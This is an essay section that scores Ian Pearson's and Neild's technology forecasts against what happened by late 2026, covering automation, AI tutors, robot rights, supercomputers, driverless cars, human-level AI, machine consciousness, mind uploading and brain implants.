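The redundancy forecast came true on time. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, made headlines by estimating that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Early in 2017 the Japanese insurer Fukoku Mutual replaced 34 claims staff with a system based on IBM's Watson. The forecast was one of the easiest on the list to fulfil, because it said only that people would start to notice.

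Machines did not write most software by 2017. In October 2024, Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, but the same may not be true at banks, hospitals or governments, so it is debatable whether the forecast has come true even now.

There is less evidence on AI teachers. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from a well-taught class, and in less time. But the trial covered two lessons at one university, while the forecast was about most human teachers. AI has improved at marking. In 2023, Yeadon and Hardy found that GPT-3.5 agreed with human markers only about half the time. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE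 Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (June 2026) found that models overwhelmingly agreed well with the examiners' consensus on more than 32,000 mock exam answers. But marking is only part of teaching, and the forecast has not yet come true.

Pearson told the BBC in 2002 that the highest-earning celebrity in 2010 would be synthetic. The 2005 timeline moved the date to 2011-2015. Forbes's top earner for 2015 was the boxer Floyd Mayweather, at $300 million, and no synthetic performer has earned a comparable amount since.

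### Rights and seats in parliament

Saudi Arabia announced in October 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. This was within the forecast window for basic rights, but it was a publicity event at an investment conference, and no law specified Sophia's rights. A very literal reader might still count it. Earlier that year, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day have the status of electronic persons, but nothing came of it. Utah passed a law in 2024 against recognizing AI as a legal person.

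The timeline does not specify which parliament would have an AI member. Elon University, which reprints some of its entries in an archive of old predictions, interprets it as the British one. A businessman stood for that parliament in 2024 with an AI persona called AI Steve and won 179 votes. Albania came closer in September 2025, when its prime minister presented an AI system named Diella as minister for public procurement. But Diella is not a member of parliament, and the announcement came nearly five years after the forecast period ended.

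### Supercomputers, cars and androids

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. At the end of 2015, the fastest supercomputer on the standard international ranking, China's Tianhe-2, reached about 3 percent of that. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed one exaflop in May 2022, more than six years late. The transistor counts predicted in the same timeline arrived on time, but a supercomputer also needs someone to pay for the machine and the electricity to run it.

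The driverless car forecast is the hardest to judge. In October 2020 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix. The forecast came true on time, with less than three months to spare, if "fully auto-piloted cars" only have to exist and carry passengers. It has not come true yet if they must be able to drive anywhere a person could, because Waymo's cars work only in areas the company has prepared.

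Androids are nowhere near 10 percent of any population. In Britain alone, that would have meant almost seven million by 2020. Humanoid robots have improved a great deal since then, and several performed at China's televised Spring Festival Gala in 2026. But Liu (2026) cautioned in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* that a stage is a controlled environment and that an engineering gap remains.

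### Forecasts for the 2020s

Neild and Pearson expected an AI to gain a PhD, win a Nobel Prize and get the vote in the 2020s. All three forecasts remain open until the end of 2029.

A doctorate requires an original contribution to knowledge, and AI has already met that standard. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (October 2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof used a completely new construction. In November, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The Riemann hypothesis,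 about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI the same month.

People chose some of these problems and guided some of the work. For example, Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the AI agents Google DeepMind used to prove a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. But doctoral students also have supervisors, and the PhD forecast was on time if doing the work is enough to fulfill it.

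However, the timeline's wording is again "gains", and the first AI to meet that wording may be much less impressive. Xinhua's *China's first robot PhD student embarks on artistic AI journey* (2025) describes Xueba 01, a humanoid robot that the Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted to a four-year doctoral program in digital performance design. If it graduates on schedule in 2029, the forecast will have come true in name.

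The Nobel forecast is similarly hard to judge. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize recognized AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but it went to the system's makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper. The mathematical proofs don't count toward this forecast because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The forecast that AI would get the vote has not come true in any country.

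### The score

Under strict counting, one of the fourteen forecasts in the table was right (7 percent), or two if Waymo's service in Phoenix counts (14 percent). Lenient counting adds the four clearly late forecasts to the first one, making five (36 percent). Accepting every arguable case as well makes nine (64 percent).

Only five of the fourteen forecasts were due within ten years: the chatbots, the two school exams, the exaflop computer and the synthetic celebrity. None came true on time. Four have come true since, six to fourteen years late, so the score is 80 percent if late forecasts count as correct. These five were bolder than most of the timeline, so their score is not an estimate of its overall accuracy.

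Every miss among the fourteen forecasts predicted something too soon, and none of the fourteen came true before its window opened. The forecasts that came true late were mostly about what a machine could do, and a reader in 2005 who added about ten years to each of them would have done fairly well. Most of those that still have not come true depend on voters, lawmakers, audiences or buyers, and adding a fixed number of years would not have fixed them.

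Neild and Pearson were less optimistic about 3D printers in their timeline. They did not expect them in homes until the 2020s, but hobbyists could buy a kit for one in 2009.

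## Human-level AI, conscious machines and mind uploading

Besides the exam forecasts, which were steps toward a machine as intelligent as a person, Pearson gave dates for that machine and for a conscious one. In *Technology Timeline*, Pearson (2000) wrote that synthetic life forms would catch up with human intelligence "in overall terms" before 2020, though there would still be a few things only people could do. He also expected machines to be developing most new knowledge by 2020. He began by admitting that nobody knows precisely what life in 2020 will be like, but he worded these forecasts as things that would happen.

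His most widely reported forecast about conscious machines was more cautious. In May 2005 he told the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, that it was "possible to make a conscious computer" of superhuman intelligence before 2020, but added that not everyone agreed, according to AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005). BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download* (2005) similarly wrote that such a computer "could be available by 2020". But Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* reported that Pearson thought "we'll see" conscious computers by then. If no conscious computer existed in 2020, that would make Engadget's version wrong without disproving Pearson's claim that one was possible.

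Pearson himself was not consistent about this. *A Glimpse of the Future* (Pearson, 2005), the summary of a talk he gave to telecoms engineers that July, predicts flatly that AI "will rise to superhuman levels before 2020", though it does not mention consciousness. A month later, Neild and Pearson put robots "physically and mentally superior to humans" in the 2030s. They listed self-aware machine intelligence only as a wild card, an event that could happen at almost any time after a given date, here 2015. Some of the difference may be because Pearson had a co-author, and because the robots also had to be physically superior.

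In a June 2009 article for Times Higher Education, Pearson again gave 2020 as the date for conscious machines. In 2016 he told Business Insider that conscious computers were "very feasible" by 2025 and perhaps by 2020, when DeepMind might have a computer that was both superhuman and conscious. By 2018, according to Champions Speakers, he was predicting that AI would be "billions of times" smarter than people and saying that people should merge with it to survive.

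Only the 2016 forecast was for a date within the ten-year horizon. The 2000 forecast was for twenty years ahead, the ones from 2005 for fifteen, and the one from 2009 for eleven. These forecasts are therefore little evidence for or against the 85 percent claim, however they turned out.

### The PlayStation and the brain

Part of Pearson's case was that computers would soon be as powerful as a human brain. He estimated that Sony's PlayStation 3 was 1 percent as powerful as one. VideoGamer's *Playstation 5 to be as powerful as the human brain* quotes his prediction that the PlayStation 5 "will probably be as powerful as the human brain".

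Sony had announced the PlayStation 3 six days before the interview, promising "super computer like power" (Sony Computer Entertainment, 2005). According to Game Developer, a trade publication, Sony claimed 2.18 teraflops, or 2.18 trillion calculations per second. If that is 1 percent of a brain, a whole brain runs at 218 teraflops. The PlayStation 5, which went on sale in November 2020, has 10.28 teraflops, about 5 percent of that.

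That comparison is a little unfair to Pearson, because Sony's 2005 figure included graphics operations that ordinary programs could not use. Sony Computer Entertainment later gave only 1.84 teraflops for the graphics processor of the PlayStation 4, a much more powerful console. Pearson may also have been thinking of a smaller number. He noted that the PlayStation 3 was 35 times as powerful as its predecessor, whose main processor ran at 6.2 gigaflops (billion calculations per second). That works out to 217 gigaflops, almost exactly what Sony claimed for the PlayStation 3's main processor alone.

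| What counts as the PlayStation 3's power | Teraflops | Implied speed of a brain | PlayStation 5 as a share of a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony's advertised total | 2.18 | 218 teraflops | 5 percent |
| Main processor and usable graphics power | 0.45 | 45 teraflops | 23 percent |
| Main processor only | 0.22 | 22 teraflops | 47 percent |

The forecast has not yet come true on any of the three measures. It depended on consoles becoming ten times as powerful with each generation, which looked cautious in 2005, after a 35-fold increase.

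Pearson did better with supercomputers. Neild and Pearson expected one as fast as a human brain by 2006-2010, and IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 281 teraflops in November 2005, three months after their list came out. They expected desktop computers to match the brain by 2013-2017. By the most favorable measure in the table, this was almost three years late, since a single Nvidia graphics card first passed 22 teraflops in September 2020. If a brain runs at 218 teraflops, even Nvidia's best gaming card of 2025, at about 105 teraflops, reaches only about half that speed.

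Nobody knows how many teraflops it takes to match a human brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) thought 1,000 teraflops was more likely than not to be enough, but took estimates from 10 to 100,000 teraflops seriously. Pearson's figure falls within that range.

### Why speed was not enough

By Pearson's measure, supercomputers have been as fast as a brain since 2005. This speed didn't make any of them intelligent, because speed only determines how soon a program finishes. A faster computer lets a weather model produce its forecast earlier or in finer detail, but doesn't enable the model to do anything other than forecast weather.

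Pearson expected the missing software to come from studying the brain. BCS's *2015 Lovelace lecture* (2015) summarizes a similar view from Steve Furber, a British computer engineer who built a machine to simulate networks of brain cells. Furber argued that because nobody yet understood natural intelligence, true AI was out of reach and talk of machine intelligence was specious.

Language models showed that both were largely wrong about the route. The models' designers borrowed the idea of a neural network loosely from biology, but the models learned most of their abilities by predicting text, and neuroscientists still cannot explain how a brain thinks. Hardware mattered a great deal, as Pearson thought, but computing power equal to one brain's was far too little. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put the training of GPT-3, an early large language model,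 at about 3.14 × 10²³ calculations, which would have taken a 218-teraflop computer about 46 years.

### The 2009 objection

Greg Michaelson of Edinburgh wrote to Times Higher Education in response to Pearson's 2009 article. He pointed out that Arthur C. Clarke had predicted in 1962 that AI would arrive by the mid-1990s, and said that it was still nowhere near in 2009. Michaelson thought the central problem was giving machines "real-world semantics", so that they could build rich models of reality as people do, and that faster computers and a better understanding of the brain would not solve this by themselves. He wanted governments to prioritize research into the meaning of language as they had the Human Genome Project.

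Michaelson was right to doubt the date, but no such program took place, and machines became fluent anyway. People still dispute whether they also acquired real-world semantics. In *There's No I in AI*, Pemberton (2026) argues that people who see intelligence in ChatGPT are experiencing pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds. Pemberton explains language models through the statistics of text, such as the frequency of the letter "e", which makes up about 9 percent of the characters in the first chapter of *Ulysses*.

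But letter counts are a poor guide to what a large network learns. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They found a representation of the pieces' positions in the network's internal activity. When they altered that representation, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The network had built a simple model of its world because predicting moves well required one.

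An Othello board is much simpler than the real world, and language models still make mistakes that no child would. But Michaelson's objection is now a much weaker reason to doubt that machines can be intelligent. It has less bearing on consciousness, because a machine could have a rich model of reality without experiencing anything.

### Superhuman ability

Shanahan (2015), in *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether a machine that matched people in almost every intellectual task would have to be conscious. Pearson's forecasts often treated human-level ability and consciousness as one event, but there is far better evidence about what machines can do than about whether they are conscious.

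At the end of 2020, computers were superhuman only in narrow fields such as chess and Go. GPT-3 could write plausible paragraphs but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. The forecasts of human-level and superhuman AI before 2020 therefore did not come true on time.

By late 2026 the question is much closer. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, came out in March 2026. At that time people could solve every puzzle, and the leading models scored below 1 percent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026).

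Paid work is a broader test. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development, that had taken professionals about 29 hours on average. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and human judges compared their results with the professionals' work. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

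A system that falls short of professionals on 59 percent of projects isn't superhuman overall, so the verdict on that forecast is "not yet". The forecast of human-level AI is harder to judge. AI already beats most individuals across the whole set of projects, since few architects can animate a film and an average adult would fail nearly all of them. But Pearson wrote in 2000 that only "a few things" would be left for people, and professionals still do better on 59 percent of the projects, so this forecast is arguably late.

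Pearson told CNN that, by his estimate, AI had progressed 35 or 40 percent more slowly than expected. At that rate, the fifteen years from 2005 to 2020 would become 23 to 25 years, and superhuman AI would arrive between 2028 and 2030. Given the past year's progress, that looks plausible.

### Consciousness

"Consciousness is just another sense, effectively," Pearson told the Observer, "and that's what we're trying to design on a computer". On this view, consciousness detects what is going on in the mind as eyes detect light, so engineers could build it as they build a camera. He said one reason to do so was to give computers emotions. He wanted an aircraft's computer to be more terrified of crashing than he was, so that it would do everything possible to stay in the air.

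The aircraft example is a weak argument for a conscious machine, because an autopilot that gives avoiding a crash priority over everything else would do what Pearson wanted without feeling terror. The comparison with a sense is weak for a similar reason. A car that monitors its own oil pressure detects its internal state, but few people think it experiences anything. Pearson would have to explain what kind of self-monitoring produces experience, and why.

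Researchers have since tested for something like his inner sense. In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, Lindsey (2025) identified the internal activity for a particular concept in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey then added that activity while a model was working on something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Some models therefore have a limited, unreliable ability to report on their own processing. Under Pearson's definition, that might count as a faint form of consciousness, but the experiment cannot show whether the model experiences anything.

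Asking the model directly whether it is conscious doesn't help either. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) asked LaMDA, a Google chatbot. It replied that it had consciousness and feelings, and that its questioner could not prove that they were not a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no inner life. Agüera y Arcas acknowledged that the exchange proved nothing. LaMDA had learned from human writing, in which people often describe their feelings, so it would probably have given this answer whether or not it felt anything.

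A more careful approach is to examine how a system works. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long, Bayne and colleagues derive a list of features from scientific theories of consciousness and propose checking AI systems for them. One is a global workspace, a limited store whose contents are available to every other part of the system. The more of these features a system has, the more seriously one should take the possibility that it is conscious. But this assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. According to integrated information theory, a rival account, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and the theory's main proponents conclude that ordinary digital computers cannot be conscious whatever software they run.

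Experiments on people have not settled which theory of consciousness is right. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the Cogitate Consortium (2025) recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at images. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on what each predicted. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronization at the back of the brain, which the team did not find. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, which was mostly absent. Researchers are unlikely to agree on a test for consciousness in machines until they agree on a theory of how it works in people.

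Opinions in 2026 differ on whether AI is conscious. Landymore's *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (2026) reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes it already is. IFLScience's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2026), which draws on the views of a sociologist of AI, recommended taking such claims "with a mountain of salt".

Pearson's date of 2020 was probably too early even if Hinton is right. Hardly anyone claimed in 2020 that a computer was conscious. The first such claim to make headlines around the world came in June 2022, from a Google engineer talking about LaMDA. Nobody can say whether the 2025 date was right, so a fair count has to exclude that forecast, although it is the only one about conscious machines within the ten-year horizon.

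### Mind uploading

Pearson told the Observer that he expected people to be able to "download" their minds into computers by 2050, so that death would no longer be "a major career problem". He said that only the rich would be able to afford it at first, and that it would not be routine until 2075 or 2080. Three months later, Neild and Pearson listed an "immortality chip", which would let people move into cyberspace, as a wild card for 2075 at the earliest. But IFLScience reported in 2018 that Pearson still expected immortality by 2050.

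Robotics and Automation News' *You too can become a robot and live forever* describes how Pearson thought mind uploading would work. The mind would run on servers and use an android as a body, and its owner could swap androids at will. The owner would be immortal only as long as the servers kept running. The cloud company might also keep some rights over the copy, and Pearson warned that "you may in fact no longer own your mind."

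None of these predictions is due yet, but progress in brain mapping gives some idea of how much work remains. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 nerve cells. In 2024 Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped all 139,255 nerve cells in a fruit fly's brain (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*). That is a 461-fold increase in 38 years, or a doubling about every 4.3 years. Gresham College puts the human brain at 100 billion nerve cells, about 19 more doublings. At the same rate, the first complete human map would arrive around 2108. For it to arrive by 2050, the number of cells mapped would have to double every 16 months.

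Two maps are weak evidence for a trend, and AI has greatly sped up the slowest step, tracing each cell through thousands of images. But the amount of data is also a serious obstacle. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimeter of mouse brain that took up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is about a million times larger than that sample, so a map in the same detail would fill about 1.6 billion one-terabyte drives.

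Mapping a brain's wiring also doesn't produce a working mind. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the fly's wiring to build a simulation with very simple nerve cells. It correctly predicted many of the cells that flies use when they taste sugar and feed, which is encouraging for Pearson. But it doesn't learn, and it doesn't reproduce most of what a fly does. In November 2025 the Allen Institute announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex with almost ten million nerve cells, built from data on many animals. An upload would instead have to copy one particular brain, including whatever stores that person's memories. The detailed mapping methods used so far work only on dead tissue cut into very thin slices.

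Even a perfect copy might not be the same person. Scientific American quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggests that waking up each morning is "a bit like the commencement of a new person". He argues that if this counts as ordinary survival, rebuilding a mind in a computer should too. An article in Philosophy Now attributes hopes of surviving this way to conceptual errors. A common objection is that a computer could run the copy while the original was still alive, and the original would still not want to die. Uploading also requires a conscious computer. If integrated information theory is right, an upload on ordinary hardware would experience nothing, even though it would talk exactly like the dead person.

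### Brain implants

In their 2005 timeline, Neild and Pearson expected electronic brain implants in the 2020s, but American regulators had already approved one for tremor in 1997. They expected thought recognition to be an everyday way of controlling computers by 2016-2020, which has not happened. They also expected a "full direct brain link" in the 2020s, a prediction that cannot be called wrong before the end of 2029.

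By September 2025, Elon Musk's company Neuralink had given twelve people a brain implant that lets paralyzed users move a cursor by thinking. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz et al., 2025) reports decoding sentences that paralyzed volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy. But Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, roughly one for every 100 million nerve cells in the brain, and it only reads signals from a small area. A full link would also have to send detailed information back into the brain.

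Pearson seems to have moved the date. In 2016 he told Business Insider that a link good enough to convince people they were living in a virtual world would be possible around 2045 or 2050. He also expected governments to stop most people from using such technology to enhance themselves.
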